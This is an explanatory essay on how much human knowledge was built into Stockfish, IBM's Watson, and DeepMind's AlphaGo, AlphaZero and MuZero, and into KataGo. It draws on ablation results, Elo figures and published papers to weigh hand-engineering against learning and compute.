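For more than twenty years after the match, the strongest conventional chess programs kept Deep Blue's basic design of alpha-beta search and a handwritten evaluation function. Volunteers develop one of them, the free program Stockfish, and test proposed changes in thousands of games on donated computers, so they have the measurements that Deep Blue's designers lacked.

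| Date | Change to Stockfish | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | Developers add a neural network for evaluation | +93 Elo in fast games on one processor thread, +89 in slower games on eight |
| 11 July 2023 | Developers delete the hand-written function | Between −1.7 and −2.4 Elo |
| 24 February 2024 | Release of Stockfish 16.1, the first version without the function | Up to +27 Elo over Stockfish 16, from all changes |
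| 31 January 2026 | Release of Stockfish 18, with new inputs to the network | Up to +46 Elo over Stockfish 17, from all changes |

The first gain is equivalent to scoring about 63% against the old version. According to Stockfish's announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network used simple inputs and learned from millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had already scored. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", because the program has to recalculate only part of the network after a typical move. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The network still roughly halves the number of positions the program can search per second, but its more accurate evaluation more than makes up for the loss.

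The technique also transferred between games, since programmers first developed it for shogi and others then ported it to Stockfish. But hand-written chess knowledge still mattered at first, because the searches that scored the network's early training positions relied on a hand-written evaluation function. Some of the knowledge in that function probably passed into the network through the training data.

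The old evaluation function made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code when the developers deleted it. Stockfish used it only for positions that were nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, deleting it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each, because the network had already taken over its job. The project's documentation, *Syzygy tablebases*, puts the old function about 250 Elo points behind the network by then. The gap had grown from about 90 points because the network kept improving while the developers left the old function unchanged.

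In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), Ben Krik reported that Stockfish 16 still ranked among the top 14 or 15 chess programs when he removed its neural network and left only the hand-written evaluation. This was one person's test in fast games, but it suggests that people could have kept building extremely strong chess programs by hand. Stockfish's developers dropped the hand-written function because a learned one was better and took less work to maintain.

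People still choose some of the network's inputs. In Stockfish 18, the developers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In Stockfish 19, they removed redundant threat inputs and added others that describe pairs of pawns. Both versions were released in 2026. For Deep Blue, Benjamin and the IBM team had to decide both whether a rook behind a certain pawn mattered and how many hundredths of a pawn it was worth. Stockfish's developers now make only the first kind of decision, and training on hundreds of billions of positions settles the second. Those positions are scored by a network from Leela, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, but that gain reflects changes to the training method as well as the new inputs.

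## How much of IBM's Watson was built only for the quiz show Jeopardy?

For its next public contest after Deep Blue, IBM chose a game with no exact rules for working out the right answer. In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue on almost any subject, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. A correct answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses it. Watson therefore had to find an answer within a few seconds and estimate how likely it was to be right.

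Besides winning, IBM hoped to use question-answering software in fields such as health care and customer support, and Ferrucci and colleagues describe a clear preference for reusable language technology over knowledge prepared for the show. The variety of the clues also favored this approach. Most clues contain a word for the kind of answer required, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling. A sample of 20,000 clues had 2,500 different such words, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample, so preparing knowledge by hand for the common kinds would have left most of the problem unsolved.

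About 20 researchers and engineers worked on Watson for some three years before the team's 2010 paper, or roughly 60 person-years. In that time they ran more than 5,500 experiments, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) gives final totals of over 7,000 experiments and more than 500,000 lines of code. How much of this work was specific to Jeopardy depends on how much IBM would have had to repeat for other kinds of questions.

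### From the clue to the buzzer

Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon, to explain how Watson scored evidence.

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for its focus, the part that the answer would replace. In this clue the focus is "he", so the answer should be a man. Watson then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and other texts, because the contest did not allow it to use the web. From the results it extracted several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and Watson could not answer the rest correctly.

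Quick tests cut the list to about 100 candidates. For each one, Watson searched its library again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. One of the sentences it found for Nixon was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate. One scorer counted the words the clue and the sentence shared, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest matching sequence, such as the date. Neither could separate Nixon from Ford, since the sentence contains both names. A scorer that compared grammatical structure could tell them apart because Nixon receives the pardon.

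Watson then had to weigh the scores against each other. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (2012), thought it would be difficult or impossible to set the weights well by hand, so the system learned them from about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* clues. DeepQA is IBM's name for Watson's underlying architecture. The training data consisted of 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 numerical features and a label of right or wrong. The learning method was logistic regression, which calculates confidence as

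1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a feature, each β is its learned weight, and β₀ is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three scorers above were the only features, with weights of 1, 1 and 3 and a constant of −3. If Nixon scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum would be 1.4 and Watson's confidence 80%. Ford might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a sum of −1 and a confidence of 27%.

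The real system went through seven phases of this kind. One merged different names for the same answer, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", so that their evidence counted together. Finally, Watson used its confidence and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz. Early versions took two hours to answer a clue on one processor. IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to three to five seconds.

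### The parts that served only the show

Most of this process would work for any short factual question. IBM could reuse the grammatical analysis, the text search, most of the scorers and the learning procedure, but some of what went into them was specific to the show.

People studied sample clues to decide which kinds of text Watson's library needed, and an automatic procedure then added passages from related web pages. A new subject would need a new library but not a new procedure for building it. Watson could likewise be trained on a new subject with the same procedure and new questions, although few subjects come with tens of thousands of questions and known answers. Ferrucci, who led the project, recalls in NASA's *ASK Magazine* that Watson did worse even on Jeopardy clues written after 2002, when the show changed their style to make them more entertaining.

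IBM wrote much more specialised code for wordplay. In *Special Questions and techniques* (2012), Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll describe a clue about the *Jerry Maguire* star who automatically maintains your vehicle's speed. The answer is "Tom Cruise control". No reference book contains that phrase, so Watson used hand-written rules to split the clue in two, searched for each half, and joined answers that overlapped. Other code checked whether an answer had the right number of letters, or began or ended with the right letters. IBM wrote a few dozen classes of such constraints by hand.

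Watson could also infer constraints that this code had missed. The show reveals the correct answer after each clue, and IBM had statistics on about 75,000 past answers, which showed how often a pattern would occur by chance. Watson applied an inferred constraint to the rest of a category once the constraint's estimated probability passed 96%. In one category, it inferred after three revealed answers that every answer had to contain four I's.

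Puzzles like "Tom Cruise control" made up only 2–3% of clues, but they usually filled a whole category of five, and getting all five wrong could lose the game. A larger share of clues needed some special treatment. Prager and colleagues estimate that about 4% were fill-in-the-blank questions, 1% had a pun on the answer and 13% had a constraint on the answer's letters or form. With the rarer types, these add up to about a fifth of all clues, or less if the groups overlap.

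Some of Watson's engineering had nothing to do with finding answers. The IBM team built statistical models of human contestants and used reinforcement learning to choose clues and decide how much to bet. They also prepared Watson for the host asking a contestant to be more specific. In a practice game, Watson answered "sword" to a clue about King Arthur. When the host asked for more, it was able to answer "Excalibur" because it had already merged the two answers and recorded which was more specific.

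IBM also avoided some of the show's difficulties through an agreement to exclude clues with pictures, sound or special instructions. In one excluded type, for example, contestants had to name a bomber from a photograph. Watson therefore won a version of *Jeopardy!* that a program could play by processing text alone.

The team limited narrow fixes by estimating, before they worked on a type of error, how much Watson would gain if they solved it completely. Brown and colleagues describe a clue about *Ivanhoe* that contained both "his" and "her", where Watson could not reliably tell which pronoun stood for the answer. The team left this problem alone because they found that such clues were extremely rare and that the difficulty came from the show's unusual phrasing, although it had looked like a common language problem. This procedure makes Watson's engineering less specialised than Deep Blue's,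 although the pressure to win remained. By 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues reported that progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or highly specialised.

### What happened when IBM removed parts

The Watson team published ablation tests, which nobody did for Deep Blue. Brown and colleagues tested several versions of Watson on 3,508 unseen clues. The full system ranked the right answer first for 71.1% of them. With all 50 of its evidence scorers removed, it did so for 50.0%, a drop of about 21 percentage points. Removing a single scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one point, and the drop was rarely large enough to distinguish from chance.

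Removing any one scorer did little harm because the scorers overlapped heavily. Sixteen of them checked whether a candidate answer was the right kind of thing, such as a country when the clue called for one. Removing all 16 lowered performance by nearly 5 points. Restoring only the best one recovered about 3 points, so the other 15 together added only about 2. Some scorers that hardly mattered in the full system improved a much simpler version by 2 to 5 points.

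Overall averages also understate the effect of components built for rare questions. A scorer for geographical relations added 1.9 points on the questions it applied to, but far less across all clues. Similarly, the code for rhymes and anagrams was bound to have little effect on average accuracy, but it could decide a game with a puzzle category.

The 50% result is a useful measure of the general parts because it came mostly from question analysis, text search and learned ranking. But IBM had still chosen the library and trained the ranking for the show, so the result doesn't measure what those parts could do with no *Jeopardy!* work. Replacing the final merging and ranking step with a very simple one reduced the full system's accuracy by 4.4 points.

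### Moving between two kinds of question

IBM also tested how well its question-answering systems transferred between tasks. Before Watson, a four-person IBM team had spent six years on a system called PIQUANT, designed mainly for the question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search technology. TREC's questions had much simpler wording than *Jeopardy!* clues, and entrants had a week to answer 500 of them. Ferrucci and colleagues report how PIQUANT did on *Jeopardy!* clues and how Watson's technology did on TREC questions, along with results for OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University.

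| System | Accuracy on TREC questions | Accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | About 33% | 13%, after four weeks of adaptation |
| OpenEphyra | 45% on the 2002 questions, using live web search | Below 15%, after minimal adaptation |
| DeepQA, 2008 | About 35% unadapted, over 60% adapted | Above 50% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 51% unadapted, 67% adapted | Close to 67% |

PIQUANT's fall from 33% to 13% shows that a system near the top of its own benchmark could be almost useless on Jeopardy. It doesn't show how much of PIQUANT was specific to TREC, because the Jeopardy clues were harder as well as different. The four-week effort was also deliberately small, and Ferrucci and colleagues accept that more tuning would have helped. But the problem was more than a lack of tuning, because they then spent many months adding published methods to the old design with little success and ended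 up replacing nearly all of it.

Without adaptation, DeepQA reached about 35% on TREC questions in 2008, far below its score on *Jeopardy!* clues even though TREC's questions were simpler. That still roughly matched the TREC score of PIQUANT, which was designed for that contest. A few weeks of adaptation raised DeepQA's score to over 60%, higher than either older system's.

The adaptation took only a few weeks, partly because the difficult components already existed. IBM and Carnegie Mellon took the components that recognised types of answer and extracted candidates from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, added them to DeepQA, and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. Under the cost formula of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, those weeks would be the full application cost only if the borrowed components had taken no effort to build. The experiment is better evidence that DeepQA made specialised components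 easy to combine than that it made them unnecessary.

The 2010 results are the best evidence that much of the work on Watson was general. While the team was working on *Jeopardy!*, unadapted accuracy on TREC rose by about 16 points, from 35% to 51%, and accuracy on the show's clues rose by a similar amount. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to questions in a different style, unless some of the TREC components from 2008 had stayed in the system, which Ferrucci and colleagues do not mention. Adapting the system to TREC then added another 16 points, about as much as two years of work on *Jeopardy!* had. So the general parts were improving quickly, but preparing the system for a particular set of questions still helped a lot.

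### Watson in medicine

TREC and *Jeopardy!* both require short factual answers, so medicine was a harder test of how well Watson could adapt. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes the work needed to move the system to a new field. Engineers trained and ran it, experts in the field checked its answers and evidence, and researchers studied the errors and invented new algorithms. The research was the most expensive part. Ferrucci and Brown expected this research to shrink as IBM accumulated algorithms, and thought Watson could spread to many fields only if it did.

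A doctor who helped to train Watson describes three kinds of adaptation in slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute. Content adaptation adds medical textbooks, guidelines and articles to Watson's library. Training adaptation uses medical questions with known answers to set new weights. Functional adaptation adds new analysis and scoring programs, and comes closest to rebuilding the system.

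IBM first tested all this on Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for medical trainees that resembles *Jeopardy!*. One question describes a disease and asks for the gene responsible. William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, reports the results from IBM's paper *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013). On 188 unseen questions, the share with the right answer among Watson's top ten rose from 49% to 77% after adaptation, which included training on 5,000 questions. The sample is small, so each figure is uncertain by six or seven points either way, but the gain is too large to be chance. A correct answer in tenth place counted as a success, so these figures do not measure accuracy as the TREC figures do.

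Hersh criticised IBM for not comparing Watson with ordinary search engines. He typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, which returned the right answer at the top each time. Three questions chosen as illustrations are weak evidence, but without a comparison nobody can say how much the adapted Watson added to what doctors could already find with a search engine. IBM also published none of the 188 test questions and did not study whether Watson changed doctors' decisions.

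Watson's design was limited on longer questions. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2014) tested the medically adapted Watson on 500 unseen exam questions, each with a paragraph describing a patient and about five possible answers. Watson got 42.0% right, compared with about 19% for guessing. Matching a whole case to a passage often failed because no single passage contained the answer. For example, to identify the affected part of the nervous system in a patient with a tremor, a student would first have to recognise Parkinson's disease.

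Lally and colleagues therefore built a new system around Watson. It split each case into separate facts, asked Watson smaller questions, such as which disease causes a resting tremor, and combined the answers by calculating probabilities. This raised accuracy to 48.0% overall, and from 53.8% to 64.1% on the 156 questions that depended on a diagnosis. DeepQA worked for short questions in general when the answers appeared in a text, but reasoning through a case required further engineering.

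Hospital work was harder still. The slides on NIST's website describe patient records that doctors could not search for a word such as "rash". The records had inconsistent abbreviations, long passages copied from one note to the next, and lists of problems that contradicted each other. A *Jeopardy!* clue, by contrast, is one or two sentences that contain everything a contestant needs. Specialists also had to teach Watson, and CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that cancer doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York were training it to improve lung cancer treatment.

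IBM's hospital business did not live up to the publicity that followed the quiz show. University of Texas auditors reported in 2016 that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent more than $62 million on a Watson-based cancer adviser, and the centre put the project on hold. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics products of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. These outcomes are weak evidence about the technology, since the auditors examined contracts and payments rather than the quality of the system's advice. But they show that the few weeks spent adapting DeepQA to TREC were a poor guide to the cost of using it in a hospital.

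## How much human knowledge did AlphaGo need, and how much was left in its successors?

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind built a series of successors that each used less human input than the one before, whereas IBM added engineering to move Watson to new fields. The Go programs are the best record of what happens when developers remove human knowledge from a winning program, although DeepMind also changed other things each time.

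In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Before AlphaGo, nobody had written an evaluation function for Go as good as Deep Blue's was for chess, and the best programs played like strong amateurs.

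### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages, which Silver and colleagues describe in their 2016 paper. In the first stage, a 13-layer policy network learned to imitate human players by predicting the next move in 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much simpler model on 8 million positions from another server. It was right only 24% of the time, but it was about 1,500 times faster.

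In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, which took one day on 50 graphics chips. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The third stage produced the value network, AlphaGo's evaluation function, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first tried to train it on the human games, but it memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so 30 million positions from 160,000 games contain only 160,000 results. The team solved the problem by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each. So even the version of AlphaGo that learned from people needed more games than people had supplied, and the rest had to be generated by computer.

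During a game, AlphaGo combined these models in a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeated four steps until its time ran out:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average result so far. The other is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
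2. When the search reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree.
3. The value network scores the new position. The fast model also plays the game out to the end from there, choosing moves for both sides, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averages the score and the rollout's result.
4. The search updates the average result of every move on the path.

The bonus shrinks each time a move is tried, so the search also explores moves that were initially rated less likely. For example, a move with a 40% probability and nine previous tries gets a bonus proportional to 0.4/10 = 0.04, while an untried move with a 10% probability gets 0.1. The search therefore tries the untried move next unless the first has clearly better results. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

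AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate human moves than with the copy further trained by self-play, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### Go knowledge in the inputs

The policy network received more than the positions of the stones. For each point on the board, the program calculated 48 values, which Silver and colleagues call feature planes.

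| Input | Planes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | Own stone, opponent's stone or empty |
| Turns since | 8 | How long ago a player placed the stone |
| Liberties | 8 | Number of empty points next to the stone's group |
| Capture size | 8 | How many opposing stones a move here would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | How many of the player's own stones a move here would expose to immediate capture |
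| Liberties after move | 8 | Liberties of the group after a move here |
| Ladder capture and ladder escape | 2 | Whether a move here wins or escapes a ladder, a chase in which every move threatens capture |
| Sensibleness | 1 | Whether the move is legal and does not fill the player's own eye, a surrounded point that helps keep a group alive |
| Constants | 2 | All ones and all zeros |

Silver and colleagues write that these inputs come directly from the rules, apart from the ladder planes, which they call a simple tactical feature. A program can count liberties using only the rules, but a programmer has to choose which of the many possible calculations are worth giving to the network, and most of these planes reflect what Go players pay attention to. The fast rollout model used more knowledge of this kind, in the form of small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate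 move and a few handcrafted features for common-sense play. It still contained less handcrafted knowledge than the models in other leading Go programs, and AlphaGo had no opening book.

DeepMind tested how much the inputs helped by retraining the policy network with fewer of them and playing each reduced network against the standard one, with both using AlphaGo's search. The reduced network won 15% of games with only the stones as input, 34% with the stones and move history, and 40% when liberties were added. The 34% result corresponds to a deficit of about 115 Elo points, a fair estimate of how much the Go-specific input planes added to the policy network. They probably added more to the whole program, because the test changed only this network.

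AlphaGo gained 250 points when DeepMind moved it from a machine with 8 graphics chips to a cluster with 176, or about 55 points for each doubling. At that rate, roughly four times the hardware during play would have made up for the missing planes. This rough estimate suggests that the hand-chosen inputs were useful rather than essential.

### Removing parts of AlphaGo

DeepMind also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different components, all on a single machine.

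| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

The full program won 95% of games against the version without the value network and 99% against the version without rollouts. Crazy Stone, the highest-rated earlier program, was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo without rollouts was better than any other Go program.

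Removing each of the three components in turn lowers the program's strength by 474, 713 and 813 points. These losses add up to 2,000 points, but the full program is only 1,433 points stronger than its weakest version. As with the features and search in the invented chess program, each component added more when combined with the others.

Every component in the tournament combined human knowledge with machine learning, so the results don't separate the two. The policy network learned from human games and used hand-chosen inputs. The rollout model used learned weights for hand-chosen patterns. The value network learned from self-play games, but the networks that played them had first learned to copy human moves. Even the version without the policy network used a simpler model with Go-specific features to suggest moves.

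### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero removed the human games, the rollouts and nearly all the hand-chosen inputs. Its network received 17 planes, which encoded the positions of each player's stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. The history is necessary because Go forbids repeating certain positions.

A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program's own search replaced the human teachers. For each position in a self-play game, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the winner. The search then looks ahead and produces its own distribution π over moves, according to how often it tried each one. When the game ends, the result z is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

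(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pushes the network to predict the winner, and the second pushes it to copy the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network in turn makes the next search stronger.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compare it with three earlier versions, each with five seconds per move.

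| Version | Human input | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | Human games, hand-chosen inputs, rollouts | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | The same | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | The same | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 |
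| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | None of these | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. This doesn't show that human knowledge had been holding the program back, because DeepMind had also changed the network. To measure the effect of that change, DeepMind trained four networks on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a newer design, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. The final AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so better network design, which doesn't depend on human knowledge of Go, could account for most of the gap.

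AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same type of network, training method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but kept the human games, handcrafted input features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so the human knowledge gave no lasting advantage and may have done some harm. Because the programs differed in all three, the match can't show which one accounts for the result.

DeepMind also trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely on human games. This network was stronger at first, and it always remained better at predicting professionals' moves. The self-taught program overtook it in strength within the first 24 hours of a three-day run. If AlphaGo Zero played at a steady rate, that took at most 1.6 million games, about ten for each of the 160,000 human games. So about a day of computation could replace the head start from human games, at least for a company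 with DeepMind's hardware.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences on its own, but it learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo's inputs had included ready-made information about ladders.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to turn each position it played into eight training positions. DeepMind also allowed for draws, which are common in chess. It then trained separate networks for Go, chess and shogi with the same design and almost the same settings.

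In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. This was no cleaner an ablation than the last one, because the two programs also differed in how much they trained. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go with 800 simulations per move, while AlphaGo Zero had 4.9 million games with 1,600. If the games were of equal length, AlphaZero did about twice as much searching in training. The final AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), reports a longer run of 13 days and a similar score of 61%. The results show that a program can do without Go's symmetries, but not how much compute it takes to replace them.

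MuZero, published in 2020, learned a substitute for the exact rules that AlphaZero's search needed. One part of its network turns the board into an internal summary, a second predicts how a move would change that summary, and a third predicts good moves and the likely result. The search looks ahead through the predicted summaries without applying the game's rules to future positions. This let DeepMind use the same algorithm for Atari video games, which have no simple set of rules for programmers to supply.

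MuZero learned Go without the rules only in a limited sense. DeepMind removed the Go simulator from the program's planning but still used it in training, where it tracked the board, rejected illegal moves and determined the winner as MuZero played against itself. Such a simulator is easy to provide for a board game and much harder to provide for a business negotiation.

### What people still supplied

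Both the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers list the remaining knowledge explicitly. The AlphaGo Zero list consists of the items that someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game. For AlphaZero they fall into five groups:

- **Simulator.** Programmers supplied a perfect implementation of the rules for the search to use.
- **Board encoding.** The inputs for Go had 17 planes, those for chess 119 and those for shogi 362. The chess planes covered the pieces over the last eight positions, castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress.
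- **Move encoding.** In chess, the network chose among 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of move, which programmers organised into moves like a queen's, moves like a knight's and unusual pawn promotions.
- **Game endings.** Overlong games of chess and shogi counted as draws. Training in Go used a scoring system designed for computers, because human scoring isn't well defined until the players have settled their borders.
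- **Settings.** The amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves, with a value of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. The final paper also lists the schedule for reducing the learning rate as an exception to the shared settings.

Most of this work is translation that a programmer who knows the rules of chess but plays badly could do, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation function needed help from grandmasters. Some of the choices also barely mattered. When DeepMind replaced the chess move encoding with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

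A more recent project suggests that adapting the method to a game still takes some work. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained on eight graphics chips for two and a half days. At its deepest search setting, the program reached a rating of about 3,250 against a search-limited Stockfish 13. Braun considered tuning the settings on small Go boards, which would have taken less compute, but judged that the results were unlikely to transfer because small-board games were short and strongly favoured the first player. Techniques that had helped in Go also had to be tested again, because the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching more deeply depends on the game.

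### The dispute over Stockfish

AlphaZero's chess result attracted the most criticism. AlphaZero trained for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate its training games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won a leading computer chess championship in 2016, winning 28 and drawing 72.

Chess programmers objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves to spend on critical ones. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions, far too little to hold the 4 billion or so it examined per move at 70 million a second. It also had no opening book, and its developers had already improved on the version DeepMind used.

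DeepMind dealt with most of these objections in the final paper a year later. The new match had 1,000 games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from the championship's opening positions.

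The criticism seems to have been partly justified. AlphaZero's score of 64% in the first match corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and its 57% in the second to about 50. Other things had changed too, including AlphaZero's training run, so the match conditions may not explain the whole difference. AlphaZero still won clearly, and won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

It is harder to settle whether the hardware was fair, because Silver and colleagues ran each program on the type of chip it was designed for, and there is no neutral way to compare the two types. But even a draw would have shown that a method first developed for Go, given little more than the rules and about five chip-years of self-play, could match Stockfish, whose chess knowledge volunteers had refined for years.

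### KataGo and the price of leaving knowledge out

AlphaZero showed that a program could do without Go knowledge, but DeepMind never measured how much compute that knowledge would have saved. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) provides the best estimate. Wu built KataGo, a Go program that starts from random play and uses no human games, like AlphaZero, but has some Go-specific inputs and training targets.

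Wu mainly compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Facebook trained it on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, or roughly 74 chip-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 chips of the same model. That took 1.4 chip-years, about one-fiftieth as much. When both programs searched equally deeply, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

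To find out how much each technique saved, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time, and estimated how much longer each version took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Type | Elo lost without it | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games finish | General | 87 | 1.37 times |
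| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the failures from the training data | General | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Giving every part of the network a summary of the whole board | General | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two shortcuts at the end of the game | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 times |

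Together, the general techniques give a saving of about 3.6 times and the Go-specific ones about 2.6 times, for a total of about 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the general techniques account for 57% of the measured saving and the Go-specific ones for 43%.

The split depends on how one classifies the score and ownership predictions. If a network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, it learns little from the result alone, whereas a prediction for each point shows where it went wrong. Wu argues that the same idea should help whenever a result is made up of smaller parts that a system can predict. If these predictions are treated as general, only the inputs and shortcuts count as Go-specific, and that share falls to 20%. But somebody would still have to identify the right parts to predict for each new task.

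The factors measured in the experiments explain a 9.1-fold saving, which leaves another factor of about 5.5 in the 50-fold total unexplained. Wu thinks the short experiments understate some techniques, whose benefits were still growing when the runs ended, and that differences in software and hardware setup explain some of the rest. The best estimate is that Go knowledge made KataGo about 2.6 times as efficient, not 50 times. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, that amount of Go engineering would bring a result forward by about eight months.

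KataGo's Go-specific inputs include ladders and liberties, which AlphaGo had and AlphaGo Zero dropped. AlphaGo Zero's method works without them, but Wu concludes that it is "far from obsoleting them".

Such knowledge can also protect a program from specific weaknesses, as well as speed up its training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that KataGo's modifications protect it from some known weaknesses of other neural Go programs. They then found new ones by training an opponent specifically to beat it. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. They blocked this with a hand-written rule against passing while the result could still change, and trained a second opponent against the repaired program. It learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, and won 96%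 of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to beat any human. The first opponent lost to an amateur, but human experts could learn the ring trick and use it against several other superhuman programs. Elo ratings from games between similar programs don't measure such weaknesses, so the estimate of 2.6 covers only what Go knowledge adds to ordinary playing strength.

### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

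DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus disputed this because programmers had built in the tree search, network design and rules. He added that leaving out the board symmetries for chess also took human knowledge, and that most of the team, including Fan Hui, knew Go very well.

Marcus then compared the Go programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no built-in rules, tree search or game-specific data processing. He assumed that the Atari system could not have played top-level Go, and inferred that the Go programs owed part of their success to these additional features. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported its failure.

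AlphaGo Zero's results support him on the importance of search. The program had a rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when the network picked moves alone. Even the network's unaided strength depended on search, because it had learned by copying the search's choices.

Some replies to Marcus concern AI as a whole. He had proposed ten abilities that AI systems might need built in, such as ways to represent objects and causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that AlphaGo used, said in a 2017 debate with him that none of the ten had to be built in. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Marcus that most people in the field regard hand-written rules as useful engineering that contributes little to a theory of general intelligence. Another reply is that evolution is itself a form of learning, so what animals are born with was learned too. Marcus answers that this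 stretches "learning" to cover everything on both sides of the debate, and he is right that it doesn't help decide what engineers should build in.

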